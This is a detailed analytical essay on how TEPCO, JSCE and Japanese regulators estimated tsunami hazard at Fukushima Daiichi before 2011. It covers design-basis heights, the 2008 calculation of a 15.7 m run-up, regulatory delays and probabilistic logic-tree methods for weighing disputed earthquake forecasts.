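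Even a repeat of the 1896 earthquake would have been far smaller than the one in 2011. The IAEA reports that Japanese scientists did not consider an earthquake above magnitude 9 credible on the Japan Trench. Many seismologists elsewhere agreed, based on a physical argument as well as the lack of a precedent.

In 1980 the seismologists Larry Ruff and Hiroo Kanamori compared the world's subduction zones, where one plate sinks beneath another, as happens off north-eastern Japan. The largest known earthquakes had tended to occur where the sinking plate was young and the plates were converging fast, as in southern Chile. This made physical sense because young sea floor is warm and buoyant, so it resists sinking and presses hard against the plate above. Old sea floor is cold and dense and sinks more easily, so the two plates should grip each other less and release less energy at once. The plate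 off north-eastern Japan moves fast but is well over 100 million years old, so on this pattern its largest earthquakes should be only a little above magnitude 8.

The Sumatra earthquake of 26 December 2004 broke the pattern by exceeding magnitude 9 on a boundary where the sea floor is fairly old and converges slowly, and where the theory had predicted a much smaller maximum. The geophysicist Robert McCaffrey then argued that the pattern might exist largely because the seismometer record was so short. Magnitude 9 earthquakes may recur on a given boundary only after several centuries or more, so the record would contain none for most subduction zones even if every zone could produce one. By 2008 McCaffrey had concluded that nobody could rule out a magnitude 9 earthquake at any subduction zone.

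The plates off Japan converge at about 8 cm a year. If the boundary between them is completely locked, it stores 20 m of slip in 250 years. If three-quarters of the movement happens without earthquakes, storing the same amount takes 1,000 years. A few centuries without a giant earthquake could therefore mean that the boundary was harmless, or that it was partly locked and still storing strain.

McCaffrey's argument removed an upper limit, but it did not show that a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima was likely or when one would occur. A designer could reasonably have asked for more evidence before adopting magnitude 9 as the design earthquake. Keeping magnitude 8 as the maximum was harder to defend, because the theory behind it had just failed. Synolakis and Kânoğlu say that the new knowledge about maximum magnitudes did not change Japanese nuclear practice and changed American practice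 only slightly.

Synolakis and Kânoğlu also point to an older Japanese warning from Ando, a seismologist who studied the Nankai Trough in south-western Japan. He had argued that large earthquakes on a plate boundary vary in size and need not repeat earlier ones. The last large earthquake may therefore not be the largest possible. Other researchers had cited his paper 369 times before 2011. Synolakis and Kânoğlu argue that, by its logic, the largest earthquake inferred for the region should be assumed possible anywhere along the coast, which would have meant at least magnitude 8.2 off Fukushima.

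In *Source Models of the 2011 Tohoku Earthquake and Long-Term Forecast*, Satake and Fujii (2014) put the earthquake's seismic moment at about 4 × 10²² newton metres, some 30 times that of a magnitude 8 earthquake. The slip reached about 50 m, and all the models they reviewed have considerable slip near the trench, where seismologists had thought the plates were only weakly locked.

### Criticism of the calculation itself

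Synolakis and Kânoğlu also criticized how TEPCO computed the wave. They mainly fault a study that TEPCO presented in November 2010, which again gave 5.7 m. They describe its design earthquake as about magnitude 7.5, lower than the magnitude 8 that the IAEA gives for the 2002 calculation.

The finest grid had a spacing of 20 m, too coarse to capture the breakwater in front of the plant. Researchers used a 2 m grid that same year for a harbour of similar size in Greece. TEPCO's presentation did not name the computer model, so outsiders could not tell whether anyone had tested it against standard benchmarks. Synolakis and Kânoğlu found it puzzling that the model gave almost the same water level for a magnitude 9.5 earthquake off Chile as for a far smaller one just offshore from the plant.

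They object most strongly to the lack of any plant-level flooding calculation. TEPCO appears to have assumed that the tsunami could climb no higher on land than at the shore, like water rising in a bathtub. But a long wave that hits a vertical wall can rise to more than twice its original height. TEPCO told the IAEA that it had considered run-up, and that this made little difference because the water did not reach the 10 m ground.

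If the 4.4 m tsunami had doubled at a wall, the water would have reached 8.8 m, or 10.1 m with the tide, just over the edge of the site. Doubling the height is probably too pessimistic, since a simulation that runs to the shoreline normally includes the reflected wave. Synolakis and Kânoğlu also ask why TEPCO added no safety factor, when standards require a factor of 1.5 for earthquake shaking. They do not know whether Japan applied that rule. Multiplying 5.7 m by 1.5 gives about 8.6 m, which is still below the reactor buildings. With the 1938 source, neither a better flood model nor an ordinary margin would have produced a height close to that of the 2011 tsunami.

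Another of their criticisms could have prompted concern without a new source model. Between 1992 and 2010, twenty tsunamis around the world followed earthquakes of magnitude 7.1 to 8.8 and reached maximum heights on land of 3 to 30 m. These heights come from the worst spot on each coast, so they don't predict the height at an average site. But a reviewer who had compared them with TEPCO's estimate of 4.4 m would have had good reason to ask whether it was a worst case.

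After 2011, some American reviewers pressed for more elaborate wave equations. Synolakis and Kânoğlu call this trifle worship because it adds detail to the computation while the earthquake used as the starting point remains a guess.

### The factor of two

JSCE reported that its design tsunamis were on average twice as high as the historical ones, which was its answer to the charge that it merely repeated history. The margin came from taking the worst of many runs, because JSCE knew of no established way to calculate a separate allowance for error. The method also had a good reputation abroad before the accident, and a 2008 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ranked Japanese approaches among the most advanced in the world.

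The result at Fukushima Daiichi fits that average. The Chilean tsunami of 1960 added 2.2 m to the tide at Onahama, and TEPCO's calculated tsunami of 4.4 m is twice that. In 2011, though, the tsunami was about 13 m high near the tide gauge, more than double the calculated level of 5.7 m.

A factor of two is a useful margin if the record contains an event close to the largest possible. It covers errors in the old measurements, the seabed maps and the position of the fault. It cannot make up for a record that lacks the large events, and the recorded tsunamis near Fukushima were small. The factor was also an average over many places. JSCE required only that the design tsunami be higher than the historical ones, not twice as high.

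### What JSCE changed in 2016

In the preface to JSCE's *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan 2016* (2016), the committee's chairman acknowledges that the 2002 method took the largest recorded tsunami as its benchmark, in the expectation that users would add new knowledge as it appeared. The new edition makes exceeding past tsunamis a minimum requirement. It tells engineers to draw on great earthquakes around the world, and on sand deposits as well as written records.

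Engineers now also must consider whether several regions could rupture together, including the zone next to the trench. One of the new edition's formulas relating a fault's area to its slip covers earthquakes up to magnitude 9.

The new edition also encourages engineers to model uneven slip. JSCE had known in 2002 that, for the same seismic moment, uneven slip produces a higher maximum run-up than uniform slip. It had compensated by giving its models of past earthquakes larger magnitudes, but this could only help with earthquakes that had already happened. In the 2011 earthquake, slip peaked at about 50 m, whereas uniform slip of about 8 m over a fault 500 km by 200 km would give the same seismic moment, using JSCE's middle value for rigidity. TEPCO's analysis suggests that separate parts of the rupture produced waves that reached Fukushima Daiichi at almost the same time and reinforced one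 another. The waves did not coincide in this way at Fukushima Daini, which helps to explain the lower tsunami there.

The possible tsunami sources now include landslides and volcanic collapses, as well as landslides combined with earthquakes. Engineers must also allow for the ground rising or sinking; the Fukushima Daiichi site sank by about 0.66 m in 2011. New chapters cover the force of the water, moving sand and floating debris, and a probabilistic analysis that uses logic trees to combine competing hypotheses.

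Engineers still follow much of the 2002 procedure. They choose a standard fault for each region, vary its parameters, take the worst result and add the tide. JSCE leaves users to choose the conditions for each site, and states that its examples set neither a universal maximum for tsunamis nor a minimum that every plant must meet. Users still have to judge whether to assume a large earthquake on a stretch of trench with no record of one.

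## Weighing evidence that the bound is too low

TEPCO had to judge evidence of larger tsunamis several times before 2011, starting before JSCE had written its method. In 1993 a tsunami struck Hokkaido, and the government told utilities to recheck their plants. In March 1994 TEPCO reported an estimated tsunami height of 3.5 m for Fukushima Daiichi. It set aside the Jogan tsunami of 869 because a 1990 study of the Sendai plain suggested that the Jogan tsunami had been no higher than one in 1611. A government advisory committee discussed the report at a closed meeting that June, and officials told TEPCO orally that the report had passed.

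In 1997 the ministry then in charge of nuclear safety asked what would happen at each plant if the water rose to twice the calculated height, since tsunami calculations could be wrong. TEPCO's figure at the time was about 5 m. According to slides from the Science Council of Japan, TEPCO answered in 2000 that a 10 m tsunami would stop the seawater pumps. They would already stop at about 6 m. The exercise could therefore show that the plant had a cliff edge about a metre above its calculated flood, even to people who did not believe in a 10 m tsunami. But doubling never became a requirement, and in 2002 TEPCO adapted the pumps to a level of 5.7 m.

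By then the Blayais plant in France, which had four reactors on the Gironde estuary, had flooded. Its sea walls were 5.2 m high at the front and 4.75 m along the sides. According to the plant's 1998 safety review, they needed to be 5.7 m high. The operator, Électricité de France, planned the work for 2000 but postponed it until 2002. On 27 December 1999 a storm drove the incoming tide up the estuary, and the water reached 5.0 to 5.3 m. The flooding disabled one of the two pairs of pumps that supplied essential cooling water to unit 1, along with emergency cooling pumps at units 1 and 2. Parts of the grid supply failed the same evening.

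Within three weeks of the flood at Blayais, France's nuclear safety institute proposed two criteria for all French plants. Buildings vital to safety should stand above the highest expected water level plus a margin, and operators should seal any that did not. The institute also named the plants that needed review. The upgrades that followed cost about €110 million, and the walls at Blayais now stand at 8 m. Acton and Hibbs write that Japanese operators knew of this experience. The operator of Blayais had accepted the higher figure but was late in acting on it, whereas TEPCO disputed whether to accept a higher figure at all.

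### The long-term evaluation of 2002

On 31 July 2002 the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion published its long-term evaluation. Its Earthquake Research Committee concluded that a tsunami earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could occur anywhere along the trench between Sanriku and Boso. In a tsunami earthquake, a fault slips slowly near the trench and raises a much larger wave than the shaking would suggest. The committee counted three in the previous 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and 1896. None is known to have occurred off Fukushima, but the committee treated the whole trench as one zone.

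One critic soon objected in a letter to the committee's chairman on 8 August, according to a record published by MEXT (2026), Japan's science ministry. The critic thought the 1611 earthquake might have ruptured inside a plate, rather than on the boundary between two plates as the committee assumed. The critic asked the committee to state that this evaluation was far less certain than its earlier ones for Miyagi and the Nankai Trough, and warned against putting such a result straight into national hazard maps. The chairman replied on 21 August, defending the classification of the 1611 earthquake but conceding that the committee knew about the uncertainty and had not yet decided how to express it.

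The criticism was serious, but it weakened the forecast for Fukushima less than it might seem. Without the 1611 event, the record would contain two tsunami earthquakes in 400 years instead of three, and the average interval along the whole trench would rise from 133 years to 200. The remaining two occurred off Sanriku and off Boso, on either side of the stretch with no recorded tsunami earthquakes.

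Documents from later lawsuits show that in August 2002 officials at the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), by then the regulator, asked TEPCO to calculate the tsunami from such an earthquake off Fukushima. TEPCO objected that the forecast lacked firm scientific grounds. It offered to deal with the forecast in the probabilistic method that JSCE was about to develop, and NISA accepted. Nobody calculated a tsunami height, so the question of interim protection did not come up.

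Using a probabilistic analysis to assess a contested hypothesis was defensible, because analysts can give the hypothesis a weight without accepting or rejecting it outright. But JSCE was still working on the probabilistic method years later. In the meantime, TEPCO based the plant's defences on the deterministic method, in which the forecast had no weight.

### The flooding study of 2006

The Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004 flooded seawater pumps at India's Madras nuclear plant. The plant shut down safely, and Acton and Hibbs cite it, along with Blayais, as a case suggesting that safety margins can usually absorb an event beyond the design basis. NISA nevertheless treated the flooding at Madras as a warning. From January to July 2006, it ran a study group on flooding with its technical support organisation, and the utilities attended as observers.

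The group assumed that water would stand one metre above the ground at a plant indefinitely, and traced where it would go. For Fukushima Daiichi it examined unit 5, where the ground is at 13 m, so the assumed level was 14 m. TEPCO's *外部溢水勉強会検討結果について* (2006), a results summary dated 2 August, also covers a level of 10 m, at which the emergency seawater pumps would fail but no water would enter the buildings. At 14 m, water could come in through the turbine building's equipment hatch and the entrance to the service building, spread through the turbine building, and disable the power supply. The group inspected the site to check these findings.

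The study did not estimate how likely a 14 m tsunami was. It also made the dangerous level look higher than it was for most of the plant, because the ground at units 1 to 4 is 3 m lower than at unit 5. The same assumption would have given 11 m for those four reactors.

Accounts differ on what NISA told the industry afterwards. According to The Japan Times' *NISA, Tepco knew in '06 of Fukushima tsunami threat* (2012), NISA officials said in May 2012 that the agency and TEPCO had both known of the risk to the power supply since at least 2006. The agency did not confirm whether the utilities had passed the finding on internally. TEPCO's *平成１８年に保安院から津波による全電源喪失のリスクを伝えられ、必要な対策をとらなかったという事実はありません* (2012) disputes press reports that the company had ignored a warning. According to TEPCO, NISA told the utilities orally in October 2006 that an assessment by the JSCE method was enough. NISA also told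 them, by this account, that a tsunami above the JSCE figure would stop the low-lying seawater pumps and lead to core damage, so plants with little margin should consider specific measures. It asked the utilities to tell their senior management, but TEPCO says it did not mention flooded buildings.

Even by TEPCO's account, NISA had described how a modest excess of water could lead to core damage. Fukushima Daiichi had little margin, because TEPCO had adapted its pumps to a water level only 30 cm below the 6 m at which it had earlier expected them to stop. But NISA made its request orally and set no deadline.

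### A tsunami check with no due date

In September 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission, which wrote the guidelines that NISA applied, revised its guide to earthquake safety. The guide now mentioned tsunamis explicitly and required a plant to stay safe in any tsunami that its designers could appropriately postulate occurring during its lifetime, "even if rarely". The commission gave no method or numerical criterion, so the requirement depended largely on how people interpreted "appropriately".

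NISA told utilities to check their existing plants against the new guide. The guide covered tsunamis among the events that accompany earthquakes, but NISA's letter did not specifically ask for a new tsunami estimate. TEPCO left tsunamis to its final report, which it planned to finish by June 2009. In July 2007 an earthquake shook TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, on the Sea of Japan, harder than its design basis allowed for. NISA issued further instructions on shaking, and all the utilities needed the same few specialists and survey ships at once. In December 2008 TEPCO postponed the final report indefinitely. Two years later, its internal schedule for the work ran to around the 2015 financial year.

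These delays had real causes, but most of those causes concerned earthquake shaking. The tsunami check was delayed along with the seismic checks, although TEPCO already had new tsunami figures by the end of 2008.

### The 15.7 m calculation

In the spring of 2008 TEPCO finally calculated what the long-term evaluation implied for its plants. Because the evaluation gave a magnitude and a zone but no source model, TEPCO's engineers took the model of the 1896 Sanriku earthquake, which had occurred more than 100 km to the north, and moved it to the trench off Fukushima. Later that year they ran a second calculation with a source for the Jogan tsunami. The IAEA reports the results of both calculations.

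| Location | Ground level | 1896 source moved off Fukushima | Jogan source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seawater intakes, units 1 to 4 | 4 m | 8.4–9.3 m | 8.7 m |
| Seawater intakes, units 5 and 6 | 4 m | 10.2 m | 9.1–9.2 m |
| Southern part of the site, near units 1 to 4 | 10 m | 15.7 m | No flooding |
| Northern part of the site, at units 5 and 6 | 13 m | 13.7 m | No flooding |

In the calculation using the 1896 source, the water in front of units 1 to 4 stayed below the level of the main site, but at the southern end it ran up to 15.7 m, which was 5.7 m above the ground. The 2002 estimate of 5.7 m was a height at the intakes, so comparing it with 9.3 m understates the change, because the new calculation also had water reaching the ground on which the reactors stood. Acton and Hibbs attribute the run-up of more than 15 m to a repeat of the Jogan earthquake, but the IAEA's figures show that it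 came from the 1896 source.

TEPCO could also have worked out the consequences. The 2006 study had found that one metre of water above the ground at unit 5 could disable the power supply. In the new calculation, water several times that deep covered part of the ground near units 1 to 4.

The result reached Sakae Muto, then deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear siting division, according to press reports collected in *TEPCO knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011). In July 2008 Muto decided to refer the question of the source to JSCE and to keep using the 2002 method in the meantime. Courts have since disagreed about that decision. Junichi Matsumoto, a TEPCO manager, said in 2011 that the company had regarded the calculation as "an extreme simulation" and had seen no need to publish it or change the plant.

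TEPCO's timeline dates the referral to JSCE to 2008, while the IAEA and the National Research Council date the utilities' request to 2009. TEPCO staff told the National Research Council that the review would take about three years and that JSCE would publish a new method in 2013. TEPCO would then have had to recalculate the tsunami height and design and build any protection. It put no interim protection in place.

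### The Jogan result and Okamura's objection

For the second calculation, TEPCO used Satake's two best-fitting fault models, from a draft he had supplied. The calculated height was 8.7 to 9.2 m, well below 15.7 m, and would have left the main site dry but put the ground at the seawater pumps under almost 5 m of water. TEPCO had told the government in 2000 that such a level would stop the pumps, and NISA said it had warned in 2006 that losing them would lead to core damage. At units 1 to 4, the water would have stopped only 1.3 m below the main site, and the models had to reproduce only the minimum extent of the Jogan flood.

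The two calculations also drew on different evidence, and both put the water far above the pumps. The long-term evaluation was based on written records of tsunami earthquakes, and Satake's models were based on sand deposits. Both calculations used TEPCO's wave model, so they were not fully independent, but an objection to the written records did not automatically apply to the sand deposits.

TEPCO decided to refer the Jogan source to JSCE too, and to look for more sand deposited by tsunamis. By March 2010 it had drilled at five sites along the coast and found tsunami deposits at the two north of the plant but not at the three to the south. TEPCO considered this partly inconsistent with Satake's model and proposed further surveys. However, a lack of deposits at a site is weak evidence that no tsunami reached it.

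Meanwhile, the Jogan tsunami came up in public in June 2009, when a government panel was discussing TEPCO's interim report on earthquake safety. Kageyama (2012) reports in *Japan planned review of tsunami risk, but too late* that Yukinobu Okamura, a tsunami expert at a government research institute, demanded to know why there was no mention of Jogan, telling the panel, "I find it unacceptable."

The interim report covered shaking, and TEPCO had announced that the final report would cover tsunamis. In July 2009 NISA endorsed the interim report and asked for an appropriate response as research on the Jogan tsunami progressed. TEPCO says it explained the Jogan tsunami to NISA in August and September. Okamura's objection had therefore reached both the operator and the regulator, but neither set a date for settling it or asked how the plant would cope until then.

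### The meeting of 7 March 2011

In August 2010 TEPCO set up an internal working group to study how to reduce the impact of tsunamis. Its next recorded discussion with NISA about the new figures was on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster. Masaru Kobayashi, the head of NISA's earthquake-safety section, had called the meeting after hearing about the Jogan research.

The meeting lasted 30 to 40 minutes. TEPCO presented a three-page paper, stamped "handle with care", with diagrams of its own JSCE-based estimate and two higher projections. Kageyama describes the highest figure as about 10 m, which matches the calculated level at the intakes rather than the run-up on land. TEPCO promised to review tsunami preparedness at all its plants by mid-April and to produce a new assessment of Fukushima by October. Kobayashi recalled seeing the estimates for the first time that day and telling TEPCO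 that it needed to respond quickly if they were true, but NISA ordered no immediate action.

TEPCO's paper cited 2010 research for the claim that reassessing the tsunami risk in north-eastern Japan would take another two or three years. Yuichi Namegaya, the researcher, later told Kageyama that the extent of the risk did need more study, but the danger was already evident.

### The case for waiting

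TEPCO had better reasons to doubt the 15.7 m figure than its critics sometimes acknowledge. The long-term evaluation specified no fault that engineers could model. The 1896 source came from another stretch of the trench, and nobody had shown that the sea floor off Fukushima could slip in the same way. The Science Council slides criticize the forecasters on this point. When the forecasters revised the evaluation in 2011, nine years after the first edition, they repeated their conclusion and still supplied no source data for disaster planners. They issued a standard recipe for tsunami calculations only in January 2017.

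Other official bodies had considered the forecast and declined to use it. The Central Disaster Management Council, which sets national disaster policy, concluded in a discussion the IAEA dates to 2007 that it was unclear whether planners could assume a source where no earthquake had ever occurred. Fukushima and Ibaraki prefectures also did not include such a source in their tsunami scenarios. Other utilities used the JSCE method, and NISA regarded it as adequate. Satake's team had itself asked for more surveys on the Jogan tsunami.

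TEPCO did act on tsunami estimates, raising pump equipment after the calculations of 2002 and 2009. It says that the government approved the 2002 estimate, but the IAEA found that NISA had never formally received or reviewed it. Rebuilding a plant after every preliminary study would waste money and might introduce new faults, so it was reasonable for TEPCO to want a recognised body to examine the evidence.

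Some of these arguments are weaker than they seem. TEPCO's accident report describes the JSCE method as very conservative compared with the approach of the disaster council, which plans for earthquakes that have happened repeatedly. If a nuclear plant needs a stricter standard than a town's disaster plan, the council's refusal to adopt the forecast was not enough to decide what the plant had to withstand.

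The borrowed source was also less arbitrary than it sounds, because the 1896 earthquake was a natural example to move if tsunami earthquakes could occur anywhere along the trench. The 1677 earthquake off Boso was a milder candidate, with a third less slip in JSCE's table. If the 15.7 m included 1.3 m of tide, as in the 2002 estimate, and the rest fell in proportion to the slip, the water would still have reached about 11 m, a metre above the ground at units 1 to 4. This scaling is rough, but it shows that the choice between the two earthquakes did not obviously determine whether the site would flood.

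### Which estimate had to be proved

TEPCO changed the plant after estimates made with the JSCE method, but not after the trial calculations. In effect, the existing figure stood until somebody proved a higher one. This rule appeals to engineers because it keeps a design from changing with every new paper. It works well when the existing figure has already passed a demanding test.

The 5.7 m estimate relied on the empty record for the trench off Fukushima. A rough calculation shows that this record was weak evidence against a future earthquake there. The trench zone in the long-term evaluation is about 800 km long, and the model earthquake would rupture 200 km of it. Three earthquakes in 400 years along the whole zone average about one every 530 years in any given 200 km section. At that rate, the chance of finding none off Fukushima in 400 years is e^(−400/530), or 47%.

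The empty record was therefore only about twice as likely if the stretch was harmless as if the forecast was right. Someone who initially considered the two hypotheses equally likely should then have given the forecast about a 32% chance of being right (0.47/1.47). The lack of a precedent justified some doubt, but TEPCO put it first among its reasons for not acting.

The referral to JSCE did not shift the burden of proof. It sent the question back to the body whose map had left the source out, and the 2002 figure remained in force until JSCE answered, with no provisional height during the review. The National Research Council found TEPCO's lack of urgency "puzzling", because the company was acting promptly on new information about earthquakes at the same time. An earthquake had already damaged a TEPCO plant in 2007, whereas the larger tsunami had only been calculated. After that earthquake,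 the company installed a fire-fighting system that could also inject water into the reactors and built an earthquake-resistant emergency centre, both of which helped its staff in 2011.

### Doubt about the model and protection while checking it

TEPCO could reasonably say that it did not know the answer to the scientific question of whether an earthquake like the one behind the 1896 tsunami could occur off Fukushima. But the company still had to decide how to run the plant until somebody found out, and the uncertainty did not by itself justify leaving things as they were.

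On the same rough numbers, TEPCO would have needed to be about 95% sure that the forecast was wrong to leave it out under the IAEA's guidance frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year. Let *q* be the probability that the forecast was right, and assume that every such earthquake off Fukushima would flood the site. The yearly chance of flooding is then *q*/530, which falls to 1 in 10,000 only when *q* is about 5%. If only half of such earthquakes would flood the site, TEPCO would still have needed to be 89% sure. If *q* is one in three and every such earthquake would flood the site, the chance of flooding during a five-year wait is about 1 in 320, compared with 1 in 2,000 at the guidance frequency. This calculation is no substitute for a proper hazard analysis, but it shows that a person could think the forecast was probably wrong and still want protection against such a flood.

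Such protection did not have to mean building for 15.7 m at once. Stopping a 10 m wave at the shore might have required a higher seawall or a rebuilt harbour front, which would have been hard to justify on a disputed source. The National Research Council lists less disruptive measures:

- moving the seawater pumps to protect them from flooding
- raising the generators, batteries and switchboards, or sealing the entrances to the buildings that housed them
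- keeping additional backup equipment on higher ground

It cautions that these might not have been enough against the 2011 tsunami, but they could have reduced the damage and given operators more time to restore power. Several would have been useful whichever source was right, since they did not depend on the wave's exact height or direction.

A neighbouring utility, the Japan Atomic Power Company, did act on a figure from outside the JSCE method. In 2002 it calculated a tsunami height of about 4.9 m above Tokyo Bay's mean sea level for its Tokai Daini plant, south of Fukushima. After Ibaraki Prefecture's 2007 disaster scenario gave 5.7 m, the company decided to build a higher wall around the plant's emergency seawater pumps. Its decision was easier than TEPCO's, because the new figure was less than a metre higher and came from an official plan. In 2011 the tsunami there reached 5.4 m, above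 the old estimate and below the new one. Water entered part of the pump area, where workers had not finished sealing the openings, but enough pumps survived to cool the reactor.

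## Attaching a probability and deciding how much protection to buy

In 2002 TEPCO offered to assess the long-term evaluation by a probabilistic method. Such a method produces a frequency, which an operator can compare with a safety target or weigh against the cost of a seawall.

Probabilistic tsunami hazard analysis estimates how often, on average, a tsunami will exceed each height at a site. Engineers commonly made such estimates for earthquake shaking but rarely for tsunamis, according to Annaka, Satake and colleagues in *Probabilistic tsunami hazard analysis based on logic-tree approach*.

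### From a list of earthquakes to a hazard curve

Analysts list the earthquake sources that could send a tsunami to the site and estimate how many times a year each one ruptures. Simulations then give a typical height at the site for each source. Real tsunamis scatter around the calculated height, so the analysts also estimate the chance that the water exceeds a height *h* when source *i* ruptures. The exceedance frequency is the sum over all sources:

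λ(*h*) = Σ *ν*ᵢ P(*H* > *h* | *i*)

Here *ν*ᵢ is the yearly rate of source *i*, and *H* is the height the water reaches. The hazard curve is a plot of λ against *h*.

Suppose the only source is an earthquake that occurs once in 530 years and typically raises the water to 15.7 m, the run-up TEPCO calculated in 2008. Suppose also that real heights scatter around that value by a factor of 1.45, the limit JSCE set when testing fault models, and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

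| Height | Share of these earthquakes that exceed it | Exceedance frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 89% | 1 in 600 a year |
| 15.7 m | 50% | 1 in 1,060 a year |
| 20 m | 26% | 1 in 2,100 a year |

On these assumptions, a wall built to 15.7 m would be too low half the time. That somewhat overstates the risk, because TEPCO had placed the fault in the worst position for the plant. Even so, the curve shows some risk at every height, whereas a deterministic assessment produces a single figure.

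The scatter in the table is chance variation, or aleatory uncertainty. Even someone who understood the fault perfectly could not say in which year it would slip. The question of whether a tsunami earthquake can happen off Fukushima at all has a yes-or-no answer that research might find, so the uncertainty about it is called epistemic.

Analysts average over chance variation to get one hazard curve, but they draw a separate curve for each combination of competing hypotheses. They set out the combinations in a logic tree. Each fork is a disputed question, each branch is an answer with a weight, and the weights at a fork add up to one. Annaka, Satake and colleagues (2007), in *Logic-tree Approach for Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis*, built forks for the source zones, the size and frequency of earthquakes, the fault models and the error in the calculated tsunami heights. They reported the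 weighted mean of all the curves, along with percentiles from the 5th to the 95th to show how much the curves differed.

### The Miami paper

In July 2006, engineers from TEPCO and an affiliated consultancy presented *Development of a Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis in Japan* (Takeda, Annaka and colleagues, 2006) at ICONE-14, a nuclear engineering conference in Miami. They acknowledged that a tsunami could exceed the design height an operator had set, because so much about tsunamis was uncertain. They used the logic tree described above, taking the weights for competing hypotheses from a questionnaire to tsunami and earthquake experts and the weights for errors in estimated values from historical data.

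Experts disagreed about whether tsunami earthquakes could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench or only where they had occurred before. In a 2004 JSCE questionnaire, the experts on average gave the two views about equal weight, but the seismologists among them leaned towards "anywhere".

The best-known number from the Miami study is less secure. The 2011 Reuters article *Japan engineers knew tsunami could overwhelm Fukushima plant*, carried by The Express Tribune, reported a roughly 10% chance that a tsunami would test or overrun Fukushima Daiichi's defences within 50 years, on the most conservative assumptions. That is about 1 in 475 a year. Around the same time, American nuclear engineers were circulating a slide that showed about 1 in 400 a year for a tsunami above 5.7 m, supposedly at the same plant. Woody Epstein, a risk analyst who had used the slide in a talk, later withdrew it and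 apologised. The curve was actually for Yamada, a town on the Sanriku coast, where narrow inlets amplify tsunamis.

The two figures are so close that they may both have come from the Yamada curve. But Reuters had reviewed the paper itself and may have read a genuine curve for Fukushima. Even then, "the most conservative assumptions" suggests an upper percentile, not the mean. Also, in 2006 a tsunami needed to reach only about 5.7 m, far below the reactor buildings, to test the defences. So the figure does not show that TEPCO expected a one-in-ten chance of the disaster that followed.

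The study changed nothing at the plant. In its timeline, TEPCO describes it as a trial analysis using a method still in development. The engineers noted that methods for estimating how structures and systems would fail were unfinished, so they could not convert a flood frequency into an accident frequency. Two months later, in the commentary to its revised guide, the Nuclear Safety Commission recognised a "residual risk" from events beyond the design basis and asked operators to reduce it. But the Science Council of Japan found that NISA's rules for rechecking existing plants were unclear about how to handle this risk.

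*A Probabilistic Risk Assessment Practioner looks at the Great East Japan Earthquake* (Epstein, 2011) cites a former member of the commission's staff, who told Epstein that TEPCO had not adopted the probabilistic method because JSCE had not yet accepted it. JSCE published the method in 2011, nine years after TEPCO offered to use it.

### A logic tree for Fukushima

A simple version of the calculation can use the rate from the long-term evaluation. According to a court ruling that MEXT published, the government estimated one tsunami earthquake every 530 years on any given 200 km stretch of the trench, or a chance of about 6% in 30 years and 9% in 50.

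If an analyst gives the forecast a weight of 50% and assumes that every such earthquake would flood the site, the mean frequency of flooding is 0.5/530, or about 1 in 1,000 a year. With a weight of 5%, the frequency is still about 1 in 10,000 a year, the IAEA's guidance frequency.

A second fork can account for uncertainty about the earthquake's size. The typical run-up would be 15.7 m for an earthquake like that of 1896 and about 11 m, by the rough scaling used earlier, for a smaller one like that of 1677. The chance of exceeding 10 m in each case comes from the same scatter as before.

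| Hypothesis about the trench off Fukushima | Weight | Chance that an earthquake puts water above 10 m | Frequency if the hypothesis is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tsunami earthquakes | 50% | – | 0 |
| Earthquakes like 1896 | 25% | 89% | 1 in 600 a year |
| Earthquakes like 1677 | 25% | 60% | 1 in 880 a year |

The weighted mean is about 1 in 1,400 a year, leaving out every other source. The true value is either zero or roughly 1 in 600 to 1 in 900 a year, depending on which of the three hypotheses is right. The mean matches none of them, but it combines them into one figure that can be used to make decisions before anyone knows which is right.

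The choice between the mean and the median matters a great deal. If the analyst lowered the total weight on tsunami earthquakes to 40%, more than half the weight would be on a frequency of zero, so the median would be zero. The mean would still be about 1 in 1,800. An operator who looked only at the median would conclude that the site was safe, even though the analyst had left a 40% chance that it was not.

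### Whether the weights are only opinions

The 50% and the answers to an expert questionnaire are opinions, and the minutes quoted in the court ruling show that the earthquake rate was also partly a matter of judgement. Members of the government's subcommittee said they hardly knew where the 1611 earthquake had occurred and that it might even have been off the Kuril Islands. One objected to counting the 1677 earthquake. There was also concern that a lower count would make the probability too small to serve as a warning, which is a poor reason for choosing a number. In 2003 the government graded the forecast's reliability A for the size of the earthquakes but C, or "somewhat low", for both their location and their probability.

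The rate is still substantial if both disputed earthquakes are excluded. That leaves only the 1896 earthquake, the one case that was generally agreed on, according to a seismologist who testified in court. Counting it alone gives a rate of 1 in 1,600 a year for one stretch of trench. A 50% weight lowers this to 1 in 3,200 a year, which is still about three times the guidance frequency.

Leaving a source out of a deterministic assessment is also a judgement, because it gives that source a weight of zero. JSCE's 2002 table left out tsunami earthquakes off Fukushima. The zero was never written down, so nobody had to defend it. If TEPCO had written down a weight, a reviewer could have asked why it was 0 and not 5%, and how the plant would fare if it were 5%.

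One tsunami engineer defended the zero to the courts. The expert argued that engineers weigh costs against benefits, so they should build walls and watertight doors only against tsunamis that have already happened or that scientists agree are likely, and not against every tsunami that nobody can rule out. This rule addresses a real problem, since the list of things that nobody can rule out is endless. But it requires the same evidence whatever the protection or the accident would cost, which is hard to reconcile with weighing costs against benefits. Someone weighing them would require much less evidence to seal a doorway than to rebuild a harbour.

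Experts can also base weights on data. For the Nankai Trough in south-western Japan, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion weighted competing groups of earthquake patterns partly by how often each kind had recurred, and published the weights.

The harder objection is that a logic tree contains only the hypotheses somebody thought of. Before 2011, few Japanese scientists would have included a magnitude 9 earthquake on the Japan Trench. In *Effects of the Model for Scenario Tsunami on the Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard*, Sugino, Iwabuchi and colleagues (2016) reran the analysis for the Japan and Kuril trenches with a source model proposed after the disaster, to show how much the result depended on the choice of model. Precise-looking probabilities can also give people false reassurance. Epstein reproduces an official table from January 2011 that gave Fukushima Daiichi a 0.0% chance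 of very strong shaking within 30 years, and the Hamaoka plant, further south, 84%.

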